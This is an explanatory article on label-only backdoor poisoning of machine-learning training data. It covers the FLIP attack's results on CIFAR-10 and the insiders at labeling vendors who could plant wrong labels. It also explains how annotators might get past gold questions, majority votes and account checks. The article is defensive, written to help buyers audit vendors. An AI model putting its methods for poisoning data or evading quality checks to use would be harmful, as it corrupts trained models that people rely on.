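# Malicious annotators and labeling vendors: how far quality checks stop a backdoor planted through labels

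## Background: how labels are made and what a backdoor is

A label is the answer that a machine-learning model should learn to give for one example, such as the word "truck" for a photograph of a truck, or a mark for the better of two chatbot replies. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, so the people who assign them, called annotators, directly influence what the model learns. Some annotators are employees of the company that builds the model, but most are contractors or crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks online. The buyer is the organisation that commissions the labels and trains the model. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, call it the requester, as does most research on crowdsourcing. Buyers often get their labels through a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages annotators and delivers the finished labels.

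For years the best-known source of labels was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers supplied some 14 million annotations for ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision. Amazon permanently closed the marketplace on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Many of its workers had already left for competing platforms, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the firms that now recruit people to train models. A project for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train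 the AI* (Cox, 2026).

### One image through a labeling job

Suppose a buyer has 50,000 photographs to sort into ten classes of 5,000 each, such as trucks, deer, dogs and cats. The numbers come from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images that researchers use in many backdoor experiments. One of the photographs shows a truck.

The buyer uploads the photographs to a labeling platform, writes instructions and decides how many people should label each photograph. Appen, a labeling vendor, allows any number from 1 to 200, according to its *Glossary*. The console of Amazon's labeling service, Ground Truth, which no longer takes new customers, defaults to three for image classification, according to Amazon Web Services' *Annotation consolidation*. At three answers each, 50,000 photographs require 150,000 answers.

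The first annotator may have to pass a short quiz of gold questions, which are items whose correct label the buyer already knows. The platform then gives her a page of photographs that includes one of a truck and perhaps another gold question that looks like ordinary work. She labels the truck photograph "truck". Two other annotators get the same photograph on other pages, and one chooses "truck" while the other chooses "car".

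A rule then combines the three answers into one label. A majority vote gives "truck". Appen's platform weights each answer by the annotator's trust score, which depends on that person's results on gold questions. Suppose the two who chose "truck" have trust scores of 0.90 and 0.80 and the third has 0.95. Under the method in Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*, the platform adds up the trust scores behind each answer and divides by the three annotators' combined score, so "truck" gets 1.70 / 2.65, or 0.64, and "car" gets 0.36. The answer with the highest score becomes the label. For jobs that collect one answer per item, Appen also offers a follow-up review in which a second person accepts, corrects or rejects a sample of each annotator's work.

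The buyer then downloads a file. It can list every annotator's answers, but the version used for training has one row per photograph, with the winning label. That version omits the dissenting "car" answer and any record of who answered.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is behavior hidden in a trained model that appears only when an input carries a trigger, a pattern or feature the attacker has chosen. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) gives the standard illustration, a model that classifies pictures of trucks correctly but labels them "deer" when someone adds a particular pattern. Truck is the source class, the true class of the inputs under attack, and deer is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to assign to them.

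The pattern can be faint. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured a trigger made of gentle waves across the whole image. It changes 951 of the 1,024 pixels, but none by more than 6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly.
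- Attack success rate is the share of triggered source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class. If 1,000 test photographs of trucks carry the trigger and the model calls 990 of them deer, the rate is 99%.

An attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. A buyer who tests a new model only on ordinary photographs measures its clean accuracy, and has no reason to suspect a backdoor if that is normal. The attack success rate also needs a baseline, because models misclassify some images even without tampering. When Dey and Islam trained a model on correct labels, it classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A rate of 6% would therefore be strong evidence of tampering for trucks classified as deer, but no evidence for dogs classified as cats.

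Wrong labels can also do damage without any trigger. If enough trucks are labeled "deer", the model will start to misclassify ordinary trucks, and Jha and colleagues note that attackers can easily cause this by changing only the labels. Ordinary testing reveals this kind of damage, but it may not reveal a backdoor.

### Backdoors with and without altered images

In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the input and the label of some training examples. For example, he stamps the trigger on some photographs of trucks and changes their labels to "deer". The model learns to rely on the trigger because it predicts "deer" more reliably than anything else in those pictures. Because the other training examples are untouched, the model still recognises trucks without the trigger.

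*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) traces how triggers developed from visible marks, such as bright pixels in a corner, to changes too faint for people to see. Then came clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), these attacks appeal to attackers because a person who inspects an altered example finds nothing wrong with its label. All of these attacks still require access to the training images.

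A label-only backdoor does not. Every photograph stays exactly as the buyer collected it, and the attacker changes nothing except labels. (Some researchers call this a clean-image attack, which is easy to confuse with a clean-label one.)

Planting a backdoor through labels alone seemed impossible, with good reason. A model seemed to need training images that contained the trigger, and a buyer who took the photographs knew that none of them did. A few wrong labels also make little difference to a model's overall performance. Companies therefore regarded outsourced labeling as safe even when they did not trust the people doing it. Experiments with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from labels that another assigns, supported this view. Jha and colleagues took a model with an ordinary backdoor, whose attack success rate was 99.8%, and used it to label clean images for a second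 model. The second model's rate was 0.2%, so the backdoor had not passed through the labels.

This reasoning was incomplete because ordinary photographs already differ in many small ways, and an attacker can use those differences to choose which photographs to mislabel. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* gives a simple example. If every training picture taken on a cloudy day carries the same label, a model may learn to assign that label to any picture with clouds, whatever else it shows. The attacker changes only the labels and relies on a feature already in the pictures. The same principle extends to artificial triggers when the attacker uses subtler features. Jha and colleagues' FLIP attack achieved near-perfect success by changing only 2% of the labels.

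A label-only attack is easier for the buyer to spot than a clean-label attack, which leaves labels that look right. If the attacker labels photographs of trucks "deer", anyone who looks at one can see the mistake. Quality checks on labels therefore at least examine the part of the data that the attacker changed.

### Four kinds of bad annotator

Careless annotators mean to do the job but make mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide such error into three parts: the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue or distraction. A blurred photograph misleads almost everyone, while a tired annotator may get a clear one wrong today and right tomorrow. Careless annotators also include people who cut corners, like the contractors in Cox's report who lost their jobs for letting AI do their rating.

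Spammers want to be paid for as many items as possible with as little effort as possible. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers define spammers by random answers and others by repeated patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues cover both with a formal definition, in which a spammer's probability of giving each answer is the same whatever the item's true class. Real spammers can be harder to spot than this definition suggests. In the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues studied, where 15% and 19% of annotators were known spammers, most of the spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's. Both datasets asked for opinions, though, and spammers are easier to spot when questions have a correct answer, such as whether a picture shows a truck.

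In this literature, "malicious" often means only lazy. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) applies the word to prolific workers who labeled posts without reading them. Gadiraju, Kawase and Dietze (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, likewise start from workers who exploit tasks for financial gain. A method that catches "malicious workers" may therefore never have been tested against anyone who wanted to harm the model.

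A lone saboteur wants to do harm but has no particular result in mind. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst output on purpose. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) gives a simple model of such a person, who recognises the right answer and then picks at random among the wrong ones.

The fourth kind of annotator has a planned target, such as getting a model to classify trucks with a certain pattern as deer. This annotator knows which photographs to mislabel and has a strong incentive to label the rest correctly. A persistent annotator works honestly long enough to earn trust and a large volume of work before mislabeling anything. A coalition is a group of annotators who coordinate their answers, or one person who does so through several accounts. Its coalition share is the fraction of all submitted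 answers that it supplies.

Suppose each kind of annotator labels 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten classes, and the careless one errs 5% of the time.

| Annotator | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Where they fall |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | about 50 | mostly on difficult photographs and similar classes |
| Spammer who answers at random | about 900 | everywhere |
| Lone saboteur | up to 1,000 | everywhere |
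| Planned attacker who mislabels one truck in ten | 10 | trucks only, all labeled "deer" |

The planned attacker has the highest overall accuracy of the four workers, but an attacker who wants a lower error rate has to label a larger share of the collection. Suppose the attacker wants 500 of the 5,000 trucks to carry the label "deer", the platform hands out photographs at random, and each photograph gets only one answer. An attacker who mislabels one truck in ten keeps a personal accuracy of 99% but has to label the entire collection to reach 500. Mislabeling half of all trucks seen requires labeling a fifth of the collection and lowers accuracy to 95%. Mislabeling every truck requires labeling a tenth of the collection and lowers accuracy to 90%.

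### Three families of check

The standard checks were developed to catch careless annotators and spammers, whose errors are frequent and unplanned. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, observe that most earlier studies assumed that answers follow a specific probabilistic model, although some workers adopt strategies that are not random. According to *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, the usual assumption is that each worker makes mistakes independently of the others, often at the same rate on every task. An annotator who mislabels only trucks, in coordination with two others, violates both parts of this assumption. Daniel and colleagues concluded in 2018, from a large body of studies, that crowdsourcing platforms at the time could not reliably defend against cheating or manipulated results.

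The first family is redundancy, where several annotators label the same item independently, together with aggregation, the rule that combines their answers into one label. Majority vote counts every annotator equally. The Dawid-Skene model, from the late 1970s, also estimates how reliable each annotator is. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each true class, such as how often this person says "deer" when the picture shows a truck. A common way to fit the model is to make a rough guess at the true labels, estimate everyone's table from those labels, use the tables to improve the labels, and repeat the last two steps until little changes. The calculation treats annotators' errors as independent once the true class is fixed.

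Gold questions test annotators against known answers. Appen's guide to test questions describes a system in which the buyer selects items from the collection, supplies the correct answers and sets a minimum accuracy. Annotators must pass a quiz of these items before they start ordinary work, where more gold questions appear at intervals. The platform removes anyone whose accuracy falls below the minimum, and the buyer can discard that person's earlier work. An optional setting hides the answers so that annotators do not learn which items were tests.

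The third family is agreement scores and individual work records. An agreement score measures how often annotators give the same answer. It is usually corrected for chance, since two people choosing at random among ten equally common classes would still agree on a tenth of the items. Cohen's kappa makes this correction for a pair of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha does so for larger groups. Appen reports alpha on a scale from −1 to 1 and describes values above 0.8 as near-perfect agreement. Work records track each annotator individually, using measures such as speed, results on gold questions and agreement with colleagues.

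A buyer who uses all three checks still needs to know how many wrong labels an attacker who plans ahead can place before one of them detects the problem, and whether that number is enough for a backdoor. In the collection of 50,000 photographs, 500 trucks labeled "deer" make up 1% of all labels and 10% of the labels on trucks.

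## Listing everyone who can change a label

The 500 wrong labels in the truck example could come from people other than the annotators. After an annotator labels a photograph, several other people can approve or replace the label before the file is finished, and many of them never have to answer a gold question. A buyer can find them by following one photograph through the job and noting who could change its label at each step.

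Platform workers pick up tasks online after little or no screening. Vetted contractors have passed a test or an interview and usually stay on a project longer. Reviewers check finished work and can approve, correct or reject it. Team leads settle disputes that reviewers pass to them and explain the instructions to everyone else. The author of the gold questions decides which answers count as correct. Allocators, who are easy for a buyer to overlook, decide who joins a project and which items each person gets. An engineer at the vendor exports the finished file. Subcontractors do work that the vendor assigned to someone else, sometimes without the vendor's knowledge.

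The buyer should then ask four things about each role:

- What share of the labels does this person touch? The share limits how many wrong labels the person can place.
- Does this person choose the items? An attacker who can pick out trucks needs to label only 500 photographs, not the tenth of the collection that random assignment requires.
- Does this person know the checks? Someone who can recognise a gold question can answer it honestly and mislabel other items.
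- Can this person overrule others? If so, honest answers from other annotators offer little protection.

The table gives the answers to these questions for the collection of 50,000 photographs, each labeled three times. The answers apply when annotators share the work equally and one reviewer settles every disagreement.

| Role | Share of labels touched | Chooses items? | Knows the checks? | Can overrule others? |
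|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform worker, one of 100 | 3% | Rarely, though some platforms let workers skip items | Only from experience | No |
| Vetted contractor, one of 40 | 7.5% | Rarely | Partly, from training and colleagues | No |
| Reviewer | About 14% | Not if the platform selects them | Mostly | Yes |
| Team lead | Few directly, but possibly all through the instructions | Yes, among disputes | Yes | Yes |
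| Author of gold questions | A few hundred directly | Yes | Yes, including the answers | Indirectly, by deciding who passes |
| Allocator | None directly | Yes, on behalf of others | Often | No |
| Vendor engineer who exports the file | 100% | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Subcontractor | The total for every account they use | Same as the account holder | Same as the account holder, or better with several accounts | No |

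These answers are typical, and a buyer should replace them with the vendor's own. If the vendor cannot say whether someone chooses items, knows the checks or can overrule others, it is safest to assume the answer is yes.

### Why one reviewer can outweigh twenty annotators

Each of 100 platform workers labels 1,500 photographs, about 150 of which show trucks. If one worker labels all 150 trucks "deer", the two other workers who label each truck will almost always outvote them, so hardly any of the wrong labels will reach the finished file. About 20 workers would have to collude to supply at least two of the three labels on 500 trucks.

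A reviewer can do this alone. Suppose every annotator errs on 5% of photographs, like the careless annotator described earlier, and the platform sends the reviewer every photograph without a unanimous answer. At least one of the three annotators will err on 14.3% of photographs (1 − 0.95³). The reviewer then decides the labels of about 7,100 photographs, including some 710 trucks, and needs to label only 500 of those trucks "deer". The risk is similar when only one annotator labels each photograph and a reviewer checks a 10% sample. That sample contains about 500 trucks, and a reviewer who can correct labels could change all of them.

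A reviewer decides more labels when annotators make more mistakes. If annotators err on 10% of photographs instead of 5%, they disagree on about 1,350 trucks. Poor training makes high error rates more likely, and it seems to be common. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America study based on a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% said they regularly receive tasks they lack adequate training for.

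A buyer can limit each reviewer's power by having the platform divide disputes among reviewers at random. With ten reviewers and the original 5% error rate, each would see about 71 disputed trucks, so about seven would have to cooperate to reach 500. The buyer can also count how often each reviewer overrules two annotators who agree. An honest reviewer would seldom do this for trucks, because two or more annotators err on the same truck fewer than 40 times in 5,000. Hundreds of reversals from "truck" to "deer" would stand out. To count them, the buyer needs the version of the file that lists every annotator's answers.

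The engineer who exports the file has even more power. They can change the labels on 500 of 50,000 rows without needing any annotator's vote or altering any annotator's record, so gold-question results and agreement scores stay the same. A buyer who has the individual answers can detect the change by recomputing the majority vote and comparing it with the delivered labels.

This comparison fails if the engineer can also edit the individual answers. To make the votes match, the engineer would have to change two of the three answers for each truck, or 1,000 of the 150,000 answers. If these changes were spread evenly over 100 annotators, each would have ten altered answers, and their apparent accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. The changes would look to the buyer like slight carelessness by the annotators, with nothing pointing to the engineer. To prevent this, the buyer needs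 a copy of the answers made before the engineer could edit them, such as one the platform sends directly to the buyer as annotators submit their work.

Team leads and authors of gold questions can lead honest annotators to give wrong answers. Nobody would follow an instruction to label trucks as "deer", but many labeling jobs involve judgment, such as deciding whether a comment counts as harassment. If a team lead rules that a certain kind of comment is acceptable, the annotators who follow the ruling will agree with each other, which will make the labels look reliable. If an author of gold questions marks a wrong answer as correct, honest annotators will fail the question, and the platform may remove them. The author could also tell colluding annotators which items are tests.

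### The labeling workforce in 2026

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides labeling companies into general marketplaces for small tasks, such as the now-closed Mechanical Turk, and specialist labeling firms, such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Developers of the most advanced models now recruit many of their annotators through specialist firms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation, Micro1 and Scale AI's platform Outlier as middlemen between skilled professionals and companies such as OpenAI and Meta. The work can pay $150 an hour or more.

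Mercor says it has about 30,000 people working in a typical week, and Scale AI says it can call on more than 700,000 graduates. Both figures appear in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which excerpts a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine. The companies look for lawyers, bankers, programmers, chefs, private investigators and rental-counter clerks.

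Competing developers often use the same vendor. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About 91% of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, according to a report by The Information, summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and seek Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An engineer at such a vendor may therefore be able to change labels for several competitors, so a buyer should ask whether the people who export its files also work on other clients' data.

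Training on people's ratings of chatbot replies produced models that sounded clever but were often unreliable, according to beSpacific's excerpts. Programming was an exception because software can automatically test whether code works. Most other fields have no such test, so developers now pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers during training. One criterion can affect every answer graded under it, so the buyer's list should include rubric authors.

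The reporter interviewed more than 30 workers for the same feature, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some write rubrics, some grade rubrics, some use them to score chatbot answers, and some write the ideal answer that a rubric describes. One worker, under the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and rubrics, and nobody told Katya whose model the work was for. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

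Secrecy is normal in the labeling industry. Projects have code names, managers refer only to "the client", and workers can only guess how many colleagues they have. This makes it harder for a malicious annotator to target a particular company's model. But annotators also can't tell the buyer much about who else handled the data, so the buyer has to ask the vendor.

OpenAI's projects, some with more than ten thousand contractors, include reviewers who check other contractors' work. Under instructions that Cox obtained, these reviewers must not use AI-detection software, described as unreliable there, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work. If they suspect that a contractor used AI, they must not tell that person why, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. The vendor thus tries to keep its checks secret from annotators, but the reviewers have to know them.

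### Deliberate sabotage, AI-written work and spam

The clearest account of deliberate harm comes from the contractor who told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose and at other times choosing at random. The contractor had worked on models for various companies. This is a single anonymous account, and it doesn't say how many ratings were affected. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses. That may be true of scattered bad ratings, but someone planning an attack would concentrate wrong answers on one kind of item.

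Many more contractors have let AI do their work. One told Cox that vendors dismiss people for this "all the time" and had caught "tons" in a group of thousands. A retail specialist interviewed for the Verge feature described doing it after managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The specialist turned off the software that monitored their work, asked two chatbots for help, and used another to check whether the result sounded like AI and rewrite it if it did.

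Annotators' use of AI tools affects the labels directly, although the motive is to save time or keep a job. It also weakens redundancy, because if two of three annotators ask the same chatbot about a photograph, their answers are not independent, and one mistake by the chatbot can decide the majority vote. The buyer's list should therefore include any AI tool that annotators use, whether or not the contract allows it.

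Scale AI's work for Google is the best-known case of spam on a large project. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. The project was supposed to employ experts, but contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former contractors said many of them still got paid. Some whom Scale AI caught returned by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

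The staff who assigned contributors to projects once "dumped 800 spammers" on the team of a manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work. The former manager told Inc. that there were no background checks and too few people to track the spammers down. Staff who assign contributors therefore belong on the list, because they can overwhelm the people who check labels even if they never handle a label themselves.

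Scale AI said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The evidence shows that annotators submitted bad work, but how that work affected the data Google received is disputed. The spammers wanted money, and nothing in Landymore's account suggests that they tried to make a model behave in a particular way.

### Accounts for sale

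A buyer's list can be wrong even if the vendor has checked every account holder's identity, because someone else may be doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Pay depends on the country where the account is registered, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more with a Spanish or Canadian account. Some workers buy accounts, while others rent them and share the pay with the owner.

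Outlier verifies phone numbers, identity documents and tax information. Account sellers get around these checks by using a real resident's details and a residential proxy, which makes their internet traffic appear to come from a home in the right country. To see how this works, AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a resident of Spain in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in the resident's name, but the reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. He claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work every day.

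Part of this trade is a scam, so claims from the market need some caution. Another seller took $100 from the reporters, delivered no account and asked for more money. Other contacts offered better evidence. A worker in Kenya showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before, and said its owner gave him half the pay. A man who managed a team of workers said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, one person controlled dozens of accounts, though Outlier eventually caught them.

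Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups in this trade, about 40 of which Facebook removed. Scale AI has restricted users from some countries in response to such fraud. When AlgorithmWatch asked whether Outlier could be certain that account holders did their own work, the company did not answer directly. It said that every contributor has to pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

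None of this shows that the people behind these accounts gave wrong labels. The Kenyan worker said that poor work gets accounts suspended, so renters have good reason to work accurately. Confidentiality is at risk, because strangers can see the client's material. The greater concern for backdoors is that the buyer cannot tell whether three answers came from three people or from one person who holds all three accounts and therefore decides the label.

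### The Mercor breach

In 2026 intruders stole data from Mercor without working as annotators. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the code was designed to collect login credentials and that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records.

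Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach there, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach may have exposed how these companies train their models. It also exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class-action lawsuits. Meta had not resumed the work by July.

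These reports describe breaches of confidentiality, and none mentions altered labels. But an intruder with stolen credentials has the same access as their owner, which could include permission to edit or export labels. Stolen records could also reveal gold questions or instructions for reviewers. After a breach, a buyer should ask the vendor which accounts could change labels, whether anyone used them during the intrusion, and whether the stolen data included details of any quality checks.

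None of these accounts describes a backdoor planted by an annotator, a vendor's employee or an intruder. This is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one, because a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, while spam is easy to spot once someone reads it.

### How much of a dataset one person supplies

A few annotators often do most of the work, although the table of roles was based on an equal split. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured this in three datasets used to train and test language models. CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA consist of multiple-choice questions, and MNLI consists of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

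| Dataset | Annotators | Share of the largest contributor | Share of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 17% | 70% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| MNLI | 380 | 10% | 22% |

MNLI had 380 annotators and about 400,000 examples, but one person produced nearly 39,000 of them. These annotators wrote questions or sentences as well as answers, so an attacker among them could have put a trigger in the text and would not have needed a label-only backdoor.

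Models also learned the habits of individual annotators. When Geva and colleagues tested models on OpenBookQA questions from people whose work was not in the training data, accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of questions. They recommend using different annotators for training and test data. This also helps against an attacker, because if the same person mislabels trucks as "deer" in both sets, a model that repeats the error will appear correct.

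Early chatbot training relied on similarly small groups. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and used a separate group, who had produced no training data, to test whether the results held for other people's preferences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data. The researchers chose whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and did not filter workers by how often they agreed with others, so someone who wrote well could stay on the project whatever responses they preferred. Today's projects can be far larger, but a project with many workers can still depend heavily on a few of them, as MNLI did.

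When work is concentrated this way, an attacker needs fewer annotators. In a job with one answer per photograph, assigned at random, ten of 100 equally busy annotators would have to mislabel every truck they see to produce 500 wrong labels. An annotator with a 24% share, like the largest contributor to OpenBookQA, would see about 1,200 trucks. That person could produce 500 wrong labels alone by mislabeling 42% of the trucks, and would still label 96% of their photographs correctly.

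A buyer can look for people who supply a large share of the answers by adding up each account's answers, but one person can avoid notice by using several accounts. Someone who controls 40 of 100 equally active accounts supplies 40% of the answers, though each account supplies only 1%. Each account would need to mislabel only 12 or 13 trucks in 500 photographs, which would leave it about 97.5% accurate, better than the careless annotator. The buyer should ask the vendor to group accounts that share a payment destination, device or internet connection, and calculate each group's share. Residential proxies can disguise the connection, so the buyer should not rely on it alone.

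## Estimating how many wrong labels a backdoor needs

The figure of 500 wrong labels comes from experiments with FLIP, a label-only attack that Jha and colleagues published in 2023. In their main test on CIFAR-10, 500 wrong labels among 50,000 made the trigger work about seven times in eight. With other triggers and models, the same number of wrong labels produced anything from an almost perfect backdoor to hardly any backdoor. A buyer therefore needs a range of estimates for how many wrong labels a backdoor takes, and a way to convert each estimate into an error rate that a check might detect.

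### How FLIP chooses the labels

Training proceeds in many small steps, each of which uses a batch of examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, so that the answers move closer to the labels. A conventional backdoor works because photographs of trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer" push the parameters in a particular direction. Other examples can push them in nearly the same direction. FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison") searches for wrong labels on ordinary photographs that together have this effect.

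Jha and colleagues first trained their own model with a conventional backdoor, saving its parameters along the way. They then compared two versions of the same training step, one using photographs with the trigger and the other using the untouched originals with altered labels. An optimisation program adjusted those labels to minimise the squared distance between the two resulting sets of parameters, divided by the squared length of the step taken with the trigger. If this value were zero at every step, labels alone would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. The match is imperfect in practice, but a rough match is enough to plant the backdoor.

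The search produces graded labels, such as 70% truck and 30% deer, but an annotator has to pick one class. The attacker therefore changes the labels of only those photographs for which the search most strongly favors a wrong class. Changing more labels strengthens the backdoor but lowers the model's clean accuracy.

Someone who knew the trigger still could not find these photographs by eye. When Jha and colleagues mislabeled the 500 photographs that most resembled the trigger, the attack succeeded 9.2% of the time, barely more than the 7.7% for 500 randomly chosen photographs of trucks.

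An attacker doesn't need much computing power. The researchers estimate that the simplest version of the attack takes just under an hour on one graphics processor. With 500 wrong labels, that version reached 80.7%, not far below the 87.2% of the full version, which uses 50 backdoored models instead of one.

### Results for different triggers and models

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, for trucks that the attacker wants the model to classify as deer. Each rate is averaged over ten trained models. The waves are the faint pattern described earlier. The corner patches are small black-and-white squares in all four corners, and the last trigger recolors three pixels. ResNet-32, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are image classifiers with about 0.5, 11 and 144 million parameters.

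| Trigger and model | 150 wrong labels | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, ResNet-32 | 12.4 | 54.9 | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Corner patches, ResNet-32 | 28.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Three pixels, ResNet-32 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 29.9 |
| Waves, ResNet-18 | 13.1 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| Waves, VGG-19 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 21.4 | 48.0 | 69.5 |

In the first row, the attack's success rate rose from 12.4% with 150 wrong labels to 87.2% with 500. A check that removed most of the 500 before training would probably weaken this attack greatly, although an attacker who expected the check could submit more wrong labels. Clean accuracy fell only slightly with 500 wrong labels, from 92.4% to 91.7%.

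The attack failed most clearly with the three-pixel trigger, which worked less than a third of the time even with 1,500 wrong labels, 3% of the dataset. This trigger alters the image less than the other two, so ordinary photographs probably contain little that wrong labels could link to it. VGG-19 was also hard to attack, and knowing the model in advance did not help, since labels designed for ResNet-32 worked about as well on VGG-19 as labels designed for VGG-19.

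The number of wrong labels a backdoor needs varies between datasets, and so does their share of the class. In CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has finer categories, the source class was a group of 2,500 images of large outdoor structures. The attack success rate was 45.4% with 500 wrong labels and 82.2% with 1,000, so the attacker had to mislabel the equivalent of 40% of the class to do slightly worse than with 10% on CIFAR-10. In Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker wanted tarantulas classified as alligators, 500 wrong labels gave a success rate of 56%. Tripling the number hardly changed the rate, possibly because the training data has only 500 images of tarantulas.

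Careful selection accounts for most of FLIP's effect. When trucks were picked at random, 1,500 wrong labels gave a success rate of 23.0% and 2,500 gave 42.9%. The rate reached 94.9% only when all 5,000 trucks were labeled "deer". Clean accuracy then fell to 83.0%, about what one would expect if the model got every truck wrong. Such a model classifies trucks as deer with or without the trigger, so any ordinary test that includes trucks would reveal the problem.

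An attacker who wants the trigger to work on all nine other classes, instead of trucks alone, needs more wrong labels. The success rate was 58.1% with 500 wrong labels, 88.9% with 1,000 and 95.6% with 1,500.

Dey and Islam repeated part of this work in 2026. Using the truck labels that Jha and colleagues had released, they trained ResNet-32 with 1,500 wrong labels and the wave trigger, and measured 99.7% against the published 99.8%. They also generated labels for three other pairs of classes and reached between 94% and 99%, so the method of choosing labels also works when another group applies it. They did not reproduce the corner-patch result, measuring 32.4% against the published 99.9%. However, they used one corner patch where the original used four, so the comparison isn't fair. They tested no number below 1,500, so the 87.2% for 500 wrong labels still comes only from the original experiments.

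### What the attacker has to know

These results are for an attacker who has seen every training photograph, but an annotator normally sees only some of them. To test the effect of this partial access, Jha and colleagues designed labels using a random subset of the photographs, then trained the model on all of them. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the wave trigger on ResNet-32.

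| Part of the collection the attacker knows | 500 wrong labels | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.9 | 15.7 | 21.8 |
| 40% | 45.2 | 62.5 | 74.1 |
| 60% | 68.4 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| 80% | 80.0 | 96.6 | 98.5 |
| 100% | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

An attacker who knows 60% of the photographs needs about 1,000 wrong labels to match the effect of 500 chosen with full knowledge. An attacker who knows only 20% does little better than random selection, and adding more wrong labels barely helps. That 20% contains only about 1,000 trucks, so 500 wrong labels use up half of them and leave the attacker little to choose from.

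FLIP also works best when the attacker can guess which model the buyer will train. Labels designed for ResNet-32 gave 60.0% on ResNet-18 with 500 wrong labels and 98.0% with 1,500. The attack was much weaker when the buyer started with a different type of network, a large vision transformer already trained on other images, and trained only its final layer. There, 500 wrong labels gave 14.5% and 1,500 gave 40.2%.

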